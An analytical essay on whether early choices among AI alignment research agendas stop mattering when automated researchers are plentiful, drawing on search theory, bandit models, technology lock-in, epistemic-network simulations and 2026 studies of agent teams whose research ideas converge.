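*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher named Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each holds a prize of unknown size, though she knows the odds. She opens boxes one at a time, paying a fee for each, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. Weitzman had research in mind. In his opening example, a company chooses between two untried technologies for making the same product, so it would use only one.

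To decide whether a box is worth opening, suppose Pandora already holds a sure prize of size *z*. Opening the box helps her only if its prize *X* is larger than *z*, and then she gains *X* − *z*. The reservation value of the box is the *z* at which her expected gain exactly equals the fee *c*:

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Weitzman proved that it is optimal for her to open the boxes in descending order of *z* and stop once her best prize so far exceeds the *z* of every box still closed. Each *z* depends only on its own box, so she can rank even a thousand boxes without planning the whole search in advance.

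If a box yields *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes *c* = *p*(*R* − *z*), or *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. For example, research agenda A might yield 10 with probability 0.5, and agenda B might yield 30 with probability 0.1. A is safer and has the higher average yield, 5 against 3 for B.

- When a test costs 2.8, A has *z* = 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and B has *z* = 30 − 28 = 2. Researchers should test A first. If it works they have 10, which is more than 2, so they stop and never look at B.
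- When a test costs 1, A has *z* = 8 and B has *z* = 20. Now they should test B first, and turn to A only if B fails.

Changing only the cost of a test reverses the order in which researchers should try the agendas, and the switch comes at 2.5, where both values equal 5. Above that cost, they should start with the agenda that will probably work, and below it with the one that fails nine times in ten but yields 30 when it succeeds. Weitzman concluded more generally that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation", even though the eventual winner may well be something safer.

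The order in which researchers test A and B matters little by itself, and much less than whether they test B at all. At a cost of 1, starting with B yields 5.6 on average and starting with A yields 5.5, provided they still test B if A succeeds.

### When a wrong opinion stops mattering

Suppose the early researchers are too pessimistic about B and give it a 2% chance of success instead of 10%. Later researchers inherit this estimate and compute *z* = 30 − 50*c* for B. They still test B first if 30 − 50*c* is greater than 10 − 2*c*, which happens when a test costs less than about 0.42. In that case they do what they would have done with the right estimate, so the mistake has no effect.

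Above that price it does have an effect, and the size of the effect is less obvious:

| Cost of a test | What the pessimists do | Their average result | Result with the right estimate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Test A only | 2.20 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Test A only | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | Test A only | 4.00 | 5.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | Test A, then B if A fails | 5.75 | 6.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | Test B, then A if B fails | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0 |

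As the cost of a test falls, the loss from wrongly ignoring B first rises and then falls. When a test costs 2.8, B is barely worth testing, so ignoring it loses almost nothing. At a cost of 1, B is well worth testing, but the pessimists still ignore it. The loss peaks at nearly 2 when a test costs just over 0.6. So if automated researchers cut the cost of a test by a factor of three or four, early opinions about agendas could matter more than before, and after another cut of the same size they could cease to matter. Whether cheaper research makes early choices matter less therefore depends on how far the cost falls.

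The price at which testing B becomes worthwhile falls roughly in proportion to the estimate for B. With an estimate of 0.2%, this threshold drops from about 0.42 to about 0.04. With an estimate of zero, no price above zero is low enough. An agenda that nobody lists also goes untested, however low the price, because it has no reservation value and so never appears in the ranking.

Mistakes about how much an agenda's success would be worth are harder to fix than mistakes about its odds. Suppose researchers have the right odds for B, 10%, but think that success would be worth 8 instead of 30. B's reservation value is then 8 − 10*c*, which is at most 8. A succeeds half the time, and its success is worth 10, so for any *c* above zero, researchers stop half the time without testing B. Lowering *c* helps an agenda that people thought unlikely to work, but it does much less for one that they thought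 would be minor even if it worked. Such low opinions of an agenda's value seem common in alignment, where researchers often dismiss one another's agendas as beside the point.

The answer changes again if the researchers can run only one test. As long as a test is worth its cost, they should choose A, which yields 5 on average, over B, which yields 3. Weitzman pointed out that his rule does not determine which boxes to pick when Pandora may open only some of them. If cheap AI labor lowers the cost of a trial but the processors allow only two large trials a year, the researchers should still choose the safe favorites.

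### What the boxes leave out

Weitzman listed features that his model leaves out, including deadlines, parallel search, abandoning a project halfway, and options whose prospects are linked. He thought, or at least hoped, that something like his rule would hold in a more realistic model.

Testing A and B in parallel, at a cost of 1 each, yields 5.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for testing them in the best order. Researchers get the answer sooner but lose 0.1 because they sometimes run a test they did not need. Parallel testing removes the question of which to test first, but the cost of a test still determines whether the pessimists test B. They would include it whenever a test costs less than 0.5, close to the 0.42 they required before.

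Research agendas that share an assumption are linked prospects, because the failure of one is evidence against the others. Weitzman guessed that a box would be worth opening if it were informative about related boxes, but he saw no simple rule for when to do so. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values still give the best plan for a large class of ways to learn about the options during the search. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies a version in which the searcher recalculates every reservation value after each opening. In both cases, an early opinion about an agenda can change before anyone tests it, which supports the view that early choices matter less if the evidence from related agendas is good.

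*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) relaxes a different assumption by letting the searcher take a box without looking inside. This can change both the search order and the stopping rule. In the example, adopting agenda A untested yields 5 on average. At a testing cost of 2.8, researchers should test nothing, since the best plan that involves testing A yields only 2.3. An AI company could likewise adopt an alignment method it inherited without testing it or any alternative, and the field's early favorite would then prevail.

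### Bandits, and why copies do not add rounds

Opening a box reveals everything in it. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026), which puts several search problems into one framework, treats this as the special case where a single step resolves all uncertainty. Research agendas rarely work this way, because one project gives only noisy evidence about whether an agenda is good, and finding out takes many projects.

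Statisticians model the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation with the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average payoffs, plays one at a time, and wants to earn as much as possible over *T* plays. Playing an unfamiliar machine provides information but may earn less than playing the best machine found so far. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much less the player earns over the *T* plays, on average, than they would by always playing the best machine.

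In the basic bandit, the player sees each result before choosing again. But a thousand parallel copies that start work at the same time all have the same information, and none can use what the others find until they finish. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this situation for clinical trials, where doctors treat patients in groups and have to wait for the outcomes. The paper splits the *T* plays into *M* batches, and each choice may depend only on results from earlier batches.

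Their policy is simple. In each batch the experimenter divides the trials equally between two options, then checks whether one is clearly better. If so, every later trial goes to the winner. If the question is still open when the last batch begins, the experimenter picks whichever option has the higher average so far, because there will be no later batch in which to use anything learned. With the best choice of batch sizes, worst-case regret grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)), and no other policy with *M* batches can do much better. For a million trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives these figures:

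| Rounds | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| A million (one trial at a time) | 1,000 |

With a single round, no results arrive in time to guide the choice of experiments, so a million copies choose no better than one. The first few additional rounds provide nearly all the benefit, which gives some support to the view that early choices stop mattering. If crunch time lasts 12 months and a fair round of experiments takes three, the field gets four rounds, and by this measure four is almost as good as a million. Perchet and colleagues compare two policies for a medical study in which each result takes six months. Theirs would finish in a year and a half, while a standard bandit algorithm could need up to 56 batches, or 28 years.

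Using more copies to run more trials in parallel also helps, but less than running the same number of trials in sequence. With two rounds, a hundred times as many trials cuts the average regret per trial by a factor of about 4.6. If the results of each trial could guide the choice of the next, the factor would be ten.

The sizes of the rounds matter a good deal. Equal batches do badly because too many trials go to the worse option before anyone checks the results. In the three-round plan for a million trials, the first check comes after roughly 4,000 trials and the second after roughly 95,000. An organization that puts its whole fleet of agents to work on day one has chosen close to the worst schedule available. An early preference for certain agendas also does the most damage when there are few rounds. If the first round covers only agendas 1 and 2, agenda 7 gets its first evidence a round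 late. That is a modest delay when there are five rounds, but when there are only two, the whole second round goes to the agenda chosen after the first, and agenda 7 never gets a trial.

These results are about choosing from a fixed list of options whose quality stays the same, but actual research keeps adding options. Perchet's four or five rounds are enough to choose among finished options, but developing an option may take many more rounds if the work has many steps that must be done one after another, which Ord called serial depth.

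### When an option improves with use

The bandit model assumes that playing a machine does not improve its payoff, but work on a research agenda often improves the agenda by producing tools, datasets and trained people. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance early events can commit an economy to an inferior technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains this mechanism in detail, and the mechanism applies to research agendas with little change.

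In a simple model, half of all researchers lean toward agenda 1 and half toward agenda 7. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each joins the agenda worth more to them. A personal leaning is worth 5 points, and each earlier project on an agenda adds 1 point for everyone because it improves the tools. While the two agendas are within 5 projects of each other, researchers follow their leanings, so each arrival is equally likely to shift the gap by one project in either direction. Once one agenda is 6 projects ahead, its lead outweighs any leaning, and every later researcher joins it.

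If the two agendas start level, each has a 50% chance of taking the whole field. If agenda 1 starts 3 projects ahead, its lead has to grow by 3 for it to win and fall by 9 for agenda 7 to win, so agenda 1 wins with probability 9/12, or 75%. If it starts 6 projects ahead, it is certain to win. These probabilities do not depend on which agenda would be better if fully developed.

Other assumptions about returns give different results. If each project leaves its agenda's quality unchanged, the head start stays at 3 projects, and after a thousand more projects it shifts agenda 1's share by about 0.15 percentage points. If each project makes the next one on that agenda less valuable, because researchers do the easy work first, newcomers join whichever agenda is behind, and the field eventually splits evenly from any starting point. Arthur called a process "ergodic" if different early events lead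 to the same final shares. Ergodicity is an exact version of washing out, and this model is ergodic under constant and diminishing returns but not under increasing returns.

Research probably has increasing returns at first, as a young agenda gains from each new tool and dataset, and diminishing returns later, as easy results run out. Arthur noted that two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from use run out. A head start should therefore matter most while agendas are young, as most alignment agendas are.

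Arthur's adopters consider only their own payoff, while a company directing thousands of agents can take the future into account. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the economist Robin Cowan's thesis, models a similar decision-maker, a central authority that chooses one technology in each period to maximize the expected value of the whole sequence. This authority does better than a free market but still cannot guarantee that the inferior technology loses. Poor early results can make the better technology seem not worth trying again, and by then its rival has improved. In Cowan's simulations, stronger learning effects made lock-in happen earlier and made the worse technology more likely to win. His historical case is the light water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the world market despite growing evidence that it was inferior.

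Abundant labor weakens one step of the argument. A lead of 6 projects is decisive when researchers arrive one at a time, but a director with a thousand copies could give agenda 7 six projects in an afternoon. The lead lasts only if it consists of something copies cannot quickly produce, such as supervisors' understanding or years of slow measurements. The effort to catch up must also be large, since Arthur found that a small subsidy for the excluded technology changes nothing, while a large one can shift the whole market to it. This suggests that a funder who wants to revive agenda 7 would do better with one big program than ten small grants.

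### Can researchers share too much?

Automated researchers can read one another's results immediately, but Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's experiments.

His simulated scientists choose between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random opinion, tries the method they favor 1,000 times, and updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They learn nothing from trying the old method, since everyone knows its success rate. If they all come to favor it, they gather no more evidence about the new method and never return to it.

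One unlucky batch of results can turn all the scientists against the new method at once if they all see those results. If each scientist hears only from two neighbors, someone is likely to miss the bad results and keep using the method, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that scientists in sparse networks reached the truth more often but more slowly.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions. Sparse communication helped only when there were few scientists, small batches of data and two methods of nearly equal quality. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With a hundred scientists and a new method that worked 50.1%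 of the time, as in Zollman's original simulations, the fully connected community got the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the sparse one in 100%. The connected community needed 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the sparse one.

In Zollman's problem, chance alone moves the observed success rate over 1,000 trials by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the true difference of 0.1 points between the two methods, so a single batch of trials identifies the better method only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that withholding good data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. They preferred to have stubborn or exploratory scientists who keep testing both methods, and to demand more evidence before anyone drops one.

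Later work mostly fits their account. In the simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), the whole community rarely agreed on the wrong option, and did so only in fully connected networks working on the harder problems. But small isolated groups could also get stuck on the worse option and prevent agreement. In his survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity helps on hard problems but makes little difference on easy ones. He adds that exploration is a public good, since the explorer bears the loss from a poor option while everybody gets the information, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little. A developer has an advantage over a university here because it can order some of its agents to explore.

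The reply therefore looks stronger than the original result for large numbers of AI researchers. Such a group is large and produces a lot of data, and a delay from 20 rounds to 1,977 would be ruinous when time is short. Chen and colleagues' agents also did worse without their shared forum, though one run is weak evidence.

The comparison has a weak point because the simulated scientists start with independent opinions, while copies of one model may share a single opinion. If each of ten scientists has an even chance of favoring the new method at the outset, the chance that nobody tries it is 1 in 1,024, and with a hundred scientists it is negligible. If copies share one opinion, the chance is 1 in 2 however many copies there are. Experiments on idea collapse provide direct evidence of how alike real copies think. If they do think alike, cutting their communication would not help, because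 they would agree without talking.

### Five conditions for washing out

Taken together, the models imply that an early preference among agendas washes out under five conditions.

1. Tests are cheap, relative both to the prize and to how pessimistic people were. In the worked example, a fivefold error in the odds needed a price below 0.42, and the budget had to cover more than one test. Abundant AI labor contributes most here, at least where labor was the main expense.
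2. The list is complete. Every serious agenda is on it, with a chance of success above zero and a fair idea of what success would be worth. Extra copies lengthen the list only if they think of different things.
3. Scores are honest. Results may be noisy, but they cannot be tilted toward the old favorites. Suppose a test built for agenda A records a success with B as 9 instead of 30. At a cost of 0.3, researchers would test B first, as they should, and then discard it for A half the time that it worked. Choosing the best of many results by an imperfect score makes this worse.
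4. There are enough rounds. Four or five may do for choosing from a fixed list, provided the first ones are small and include the neglected agendas. Developing an agenda with much serial depth takes more.
5. Being first brings no lasting return. An agenda's lead in tools, data and human understanding has to be something latecomers can match quickly, or something that runs out.

Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for failing another. Even if tests cost nothing, an agenda missing from the list will not be tested, and a complete list does not help if the score is wrong. Some failures are also harder to notice than others. Researchers know when they are short of rounds or money. But if their list is incomplete or their score is biased, they will see their favorite agendas win what look like fair contests year after year, as they would if those agendas were the best.

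## Whether parallel AI researchers explore different directions

Extra copies of an AI researcher do little to get agenda 7 tried if they all think alike. Anthropic's April and August 2026 studies give the most direct evidence on whether they think alike. In both studies, teams of agents worked on alignment problems with or without human suggestions about where to start, and the agents without suggestions clustered on a few approaches. In the April study, the agents without suggestions made much less progress than those with them, but in the August study they did just as well.

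### Nine agents with and without directions

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has only a weaker one to learn from. People may face the same problem with AI systems smarter than themselves. The strong model had four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the weak one half a billion, and their task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

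PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns only from the weak model. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 70%, the PGR is 0.5. The two human researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four published methods. The agents, a team of nine all running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 over five days.

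Each agent had its own workspace, and the team shared a forum for findings and a store of code. Each agent also had a different starting direction, which was short and deliberately vague. Anthropic mentions that one agent was told to use interpretability tools and another to think about reweighting the training data. Clark (2026) gives a third example in *Import AI 454*, combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labeled answers). A second team of nine agents got no starting directions.

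To measure how far each team spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, among them self-training, ensembles, data filtering, curricula and methods that use the model's internals. At each step they computed the Shannon entropy of the families in which the agents were working:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents in family *i*. With nine agents, *H* is 0 bits if they all work in one family, 0.99 if they split five to four between two, and 3.17 if no two agents share a family. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of families, so 1 bit corresponds to two equally popular ones.

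The team given directions kept exploring different approaches, while the other team soon settled on a few families of methods, especially self-training. This is idea collapse, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. Even so, the undirected team scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69. It therefore achieved more than half of the directed team's gain over the humans, and the nine short phrases of human direction added roughly another 0.3.

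Because of the collapse, the undirected team missed the best approach, but it still found a good one. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62. One searches inside the strong model for a signal that tracks the truth, another estimates how often the weak model errs on each kind of example, and a third trains first on the examples the weak model is most confident about and adds the rest later. Very different approaches could all do far better than the humans had, so a team could collapse onto one of them and still look successful, and anyone who ran only the undirected team would have had no sign that it had missed a better approach.

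The comparison used only one team of each kind, and the nine agents on each team were not independent because they read the same forum, so the uncertainty is greater than the number of agents suggests. The starting directions also overlap with the categories. An agent that starts with interpretability tools starts in the "model internals" family almost by definition, so some of the directed team's early entropy came from the starting directions themselves. The team was still spread out much later, which is better evidence.

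In the development runs, vague directions had also beaten Claude's pool of specific, pre-written ideas, for two reasons. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted compute when they would otherwise have changed course after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these runs at full scale.

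They also considered evolutionary search, in which a program selects and mutates ideas according to their scores and can keep the search varied by giving extra weight to neglected directions. But the program receives only a score from each run, so if a run fails because training became unstable, it may drop the whole direction. An agent can read the training logs, fix the settings and try again. This could matter a good deal for agenda 7, since early attempts at something unfamiliar often fail for reasons unrelated to its merits.

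One of Clark's caveats about the study is that people supplied the diversity of research directions. He sees the open question as when machines will be able to propose directions effectively themselves, because that would remove the only meaningful role people played in the research.

### Thirty human ideas as starting points

In August, Chen and colleagues took ten known alignment failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and had a team of five agents reduce each one in a small model. Four other agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Each of the five then read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a training method and received a score. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then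 took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that did nothing for one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average, although the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

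Agents also started from a human idea in 30 runs, and they scored about as well as in 30 runs without one, on the same failures and models. Chen and colleagues ran seven pairs of runs on jailbreaks and six on deception but only one on power seeking, so the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

This comparison provides no evidence about variety because all five agents in a team started from the same idea, but a smaller experiment on jailbreaks does. Its teams started with no human idea, one idea shared by all five agents, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind of team. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by computing the entropy over every eleven consecutive methods.

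| Team | Entropy at the start | Entropy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five different ideas | 1.9 bits (about 3.7 families) | About 0.4 bits (1.3 families) |
| One shared idea | 1.5 bits (about 2.8 families) | About 0.4 bits (1.3 families) |

Teams with no human idea also ended near 0.4 bits, which is roughly what ten methods from one family and one from another would give. The extra variety from five different ideas disappeared within about 20 methods and did not improve the scores. The three kinds of team had statistically indistinguishable scores throughout, though the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

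### Breadth and progress in August

Chen and colleagues also report that breadth of ideas did not correlate with progress. Across the ten main runs, entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly while scores kept rising. This is fairly weak evidence that breadth is useless, because the comparison is between different times within each run, not between broad and narrow teams. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in their first quarter, when almost any kind of search finds easy gains.

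Comparing the failures does little to show whether continued exploration improves scores, because some failures are harder to fix than others. The agents kept exploring to the end on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking, where their best scores were 57%, 40% and 96%. On the other seven failures, the best scores ranged from 26% to 82%, so neither group is clearly better.

The agents settled on very few methods, and their most common choice varied with the failure they were trying to fix. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one 2023 paper and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Hardly any of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, because each had one processor for about half an hour, a limit that more imaginative agents would also have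 faced.

Convergence is harmful only if the agents converge on the wrong methods, and on sycophancy they seem to have had good reason to converge. Chen and colleagues ran extra teams that could use only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. These teams' best methods closed 4.5% or 6.0% of the gap, depending on which data they could use. Allowing one form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs, raised this to 18.7%, and a team with no restrictions reached 26.4%. A team that divided its effort evenly among all the families of methods would probably have wasted much of it.

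Still, the agents may have overlooked something better. In two further runs, an AI judge with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100, and let through only those above 60. This made the search less conventional. The winning sycophancy method rated 64 for surprise, compared with 39 in the ordinary run and 36 for the human ideas, and the power-seeking figures were similar. Chen and colleagues report that the best sycophancy score rose from 23% to 34%, while the power-seeking score stayed at 41%.

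A separate audit, in which another AI invented new situations to provoke the bad behavior, gave almost the opposite result. The surprising power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one, and the surprising sycophancy method was worse, hardly better than no training. There was one run for each failure, and when Chen and colleagues repeated other sycophancy runs under identical conditions, the scores varied by more than the gaps of roughly 3 to 12 points between conditions. The 11-point gain on sycophancy could therefore be luck. The runs do show that telling copies to be original can move them away from their default approach, but whether the new approach is better seems to vary from case to case.

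Left to themselves, the agents produced somewhat more conventional ideas than people did. AI judges rated the 30 human ideas 42 for surprise on average, and a matched sample of ordinary agent ideas 33.

### Why starting directions helped in one study and not the other

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision, on which published methods scored about 0.2 | Ten known failures, with published remedies |
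| Human suggestion | A vague phrase, different for each agent | A complete method, usually the same for the whole team |
| Starting material | Background on training, and code for the baseline methods | A shared survey of the literature |
| Agents per team | Nine, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Teams compared | One with directions, one without | 30 with a human idea, 30 without |
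| Effect of suggestions | Much faster progress and a higher final score | None that the study could detect |

The two kinds of suggestion differ because an agent given a vague direction can still search for something that works there, while a complete method can be wrong in its details. Many of the August ideas did poorly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Agents that started from such an idea were allowed to drop it once something else clearly did better, and they ended up doing as well as agents that had never seen it. This is good evidence that copies can recover from a poor start when a score reveals it, as the washing-out view predicts, but much weaker evidence that a good start has no value.

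The value of a suggestion also depends on what the agents would have done without it. In April they drifted into self-training, a mediocre choice, so almost any push toward other families of methods might have helped. In August the default was a published remedy already shown to work, and every agent saw it in the survey before starting, so a human idea could easily duplicate it. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers. Their write-ups also cite some of the same papers. An agent that starts from such an idea begins close to where it would have gone anyway.

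This explains the scores better than the collapse. Nine different directions kept the April team spread out, but five different ideas kept the August team spread out for only about 20 methods. The August leaderboard and the instruction to switch to a clear winner may have made the agents converge, although the April agents could also read one another's results. Perhaps one family of methods was clearly best for the jailbreak problem, or the newer model was quicker to identify a winner. Separating these explanations would require giving vague directions to agents that also have a survey, which neither study did.

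In all the studies, AI copies converged when given no directions, but the studies measured variety only among methods for a fixed problem. A team that used all eleven families of methods for weak-to-strong supervision would count as maximally diverse even if no agent ever considered a different research agenda.

### The same literature on both sides

The August agents read the same literature with or without a human idea, so Chen and colleagues tested only whether one more idea helps a team that already has the field's published work. A different choice between agendas 1 and 2 and agendas 3 and 4 would have changed that published work, and no agent in the study had a different literature to read.

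Human work reached the agents by at least three routes. The survey summarized it, the agents could search the web for more, and the model had presumably learned much of it in training. The test that removed the survey blocked only the first two, since neither team had internet access. The team with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and the team without it closed 20.7%, but single runs vary too much to show how much the survey helped. A team with both the survey and the internet closed only 23.3%, and it is hard to believe that internet access did harm. Even a large and reliable difference would only have measured the value of looking things up, since the agents without a survey still ran on a model that had probably been trained on the 2023 sycophancy paper.

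The agents used scores to choose their direction, but mostly among methods that people had already developed, which suggests that early research still had a strong influence. According to Anthropic's own summary of the August study, the agents mostly converged on methods that the literature favored and improved them over many iterations. On sycophancy, for example, they used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state as it writes, to produce cleaner training examples. On the two failures where the agents changed course, they moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, both established techniques.

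Nobody knows what the agents would have done if researchers in 2023 had published a different remedy for sycophancy. They might have found self-distillation on their own, since it scored so much better than the alternative that Chen and colleagues tested, and the effect of the early choice would then have faded. Or 98% of the methods might have followed the other paper, which would mean the early choice had a lasting effect. The August data fit both possibilities because every team had the same published research from 2023.

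### Repetition among generated ideas

Studies of idea generation leave models freer to choose what to propose, and most find a lot of repetition. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an AI agent generated 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, at 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The reviewers judged ideas one at a time, so they could rate an idea as novel even if the model proposed it repeatedly.

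The figure of 200 probably makes the ideas look more repetitive than they were. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, on a computed measure of closeness in meaning with a maximum of 1. Suppose only 1% of pairs of different ideas exceed 0.8 by chance. If the comparisons are independent, a new idea compared with 200 distinct earlier ones has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of being wrongly counted as a duplicate. Under a rule like this, the count of distinct ideas will level off even if a model keeps producing new ones.

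A similar dispute has arisen over *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. If this holds for research, an organization that runs several companies' models in parallel will get less variety than it might expect.

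Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper used only a weak standard of comparison, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. They compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20% and 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but less than the original paper implied. There is also no good human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, they suspected that AI had written most of them.

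Models do not look inventive in the re-examination. In a new sample from 15 recent models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more originality. The answers became more varied by the similarity measure, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 at best, a change small enough to be due to chance. Asking for originality may therefore make the wording more varied without adding many ideas. April's vague directions were a different kind of instruction, since they told each agent what to explore.

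### Whether discussion makes it worse

Jiang and colleagues' models never saw one another's answers, so the repetition must have come from what the models had in common. Communication between agents can add to the repetition. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals, then measured the effective number of distinct ideas. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total per group rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

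How a group was organized mattered more than its size. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct proposals. Groups playing experts from different fields produced 4.7, though their proposals were rated somewhat higher for quality. Groups with a designated senior leader were about as narrow as the expert groups. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes mainly from how agents interact and only secondarily from the model. That may be true of long discussions that end in a joint proposal, but interaction can't explain why models repeat themselves when they work alone.

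*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that adding agents, lengthening the dialogue and varying the agents' assigned characters each increased the diversity of ideas. The result on group size may conflict only slightly with the 2026 experiment, in which total diversity also rose with group size, but very slowly. A thousand agents could still explore more directions than ten, even if most of them duplicated one another's work.

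Both Anthropic teams shared their findings, so the common model, the forum or both could have caused their convergence. Separating the agents would reduce the forum's effect, but the August agents made less progress in the one run without it. Zollman's isolated scientists were also slower, and they at least began with different opinions.

### Whether variety improves research

Evidence is mixed on whether more varied ideas lead to better results. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Chen and colleagues found no such relation in August, although they tracked single teams over time instead of comparing agents. A correlation across agents does not by itself show that diversity improves performance, because a more capable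 agent may both think of more ideas and carry them out better.

The November 2026 paper also compared several systems that generate research ideas. One of them, The AI Scientist, produced the least original ideas when it ran on the model GPT-5.4, though end-to-end systems like it also produced the most feasible ones. The paper's own system, which builds proposals by editing a map of concepts from earlier work, produced more novel methods than The AI Scientist. So the software around a model affects how far its ideas stray from the usual ones, and a developer can change that software without waiting for a better model.

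People can also supply the variety themselves. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas. Diversity was 0.739 when a person picked the problem and AI proposed the solution, but 0.575 when an AI agent repeatedly revised ideas to make them bolder, although the researchers had expected that agent to do well. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. Product ideas are very different from alignment agendas, but in April, too, AI explored more widely when people chose where each agent should start. If people choose the starting points, agenda 7 gets its share of the copies only if somebody thinks to include it.

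## How compute and elapsed time limit what can be tried

Even after someone has proposed a research agenda, the AI agents assigned to it need chips to run experiments. Suppose a safety team has a research compute budget of 10,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one processor of the kind used to train AI models. The budget covers 20,000 tests of half a GPU-hour each, or ten tests of 1,000 GPU-hours each. Adding agents does not increase the number of tests the team can run, and reduces it if the agents run on the same chips.

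Suppose also that the team trusts the early ranking of the agendas. It gives 90% of the budget to agendas 1 and 2 and splits the rest evenly among the other eight. Agenda 7 is better than anyone thinks, and one in ten tests of it gives a clearly good result.

| | Half-hour tests | 1,000-hour tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agendas 1 and 2 | 18,000 | 9 |
| Tests of the other eight | 2,000 | 1 |
| Tests of agenda 7 | 250 | A one in eight chance of a single test |
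| Chance of a good result on agenda 7 | Almost 100% | About 1% |

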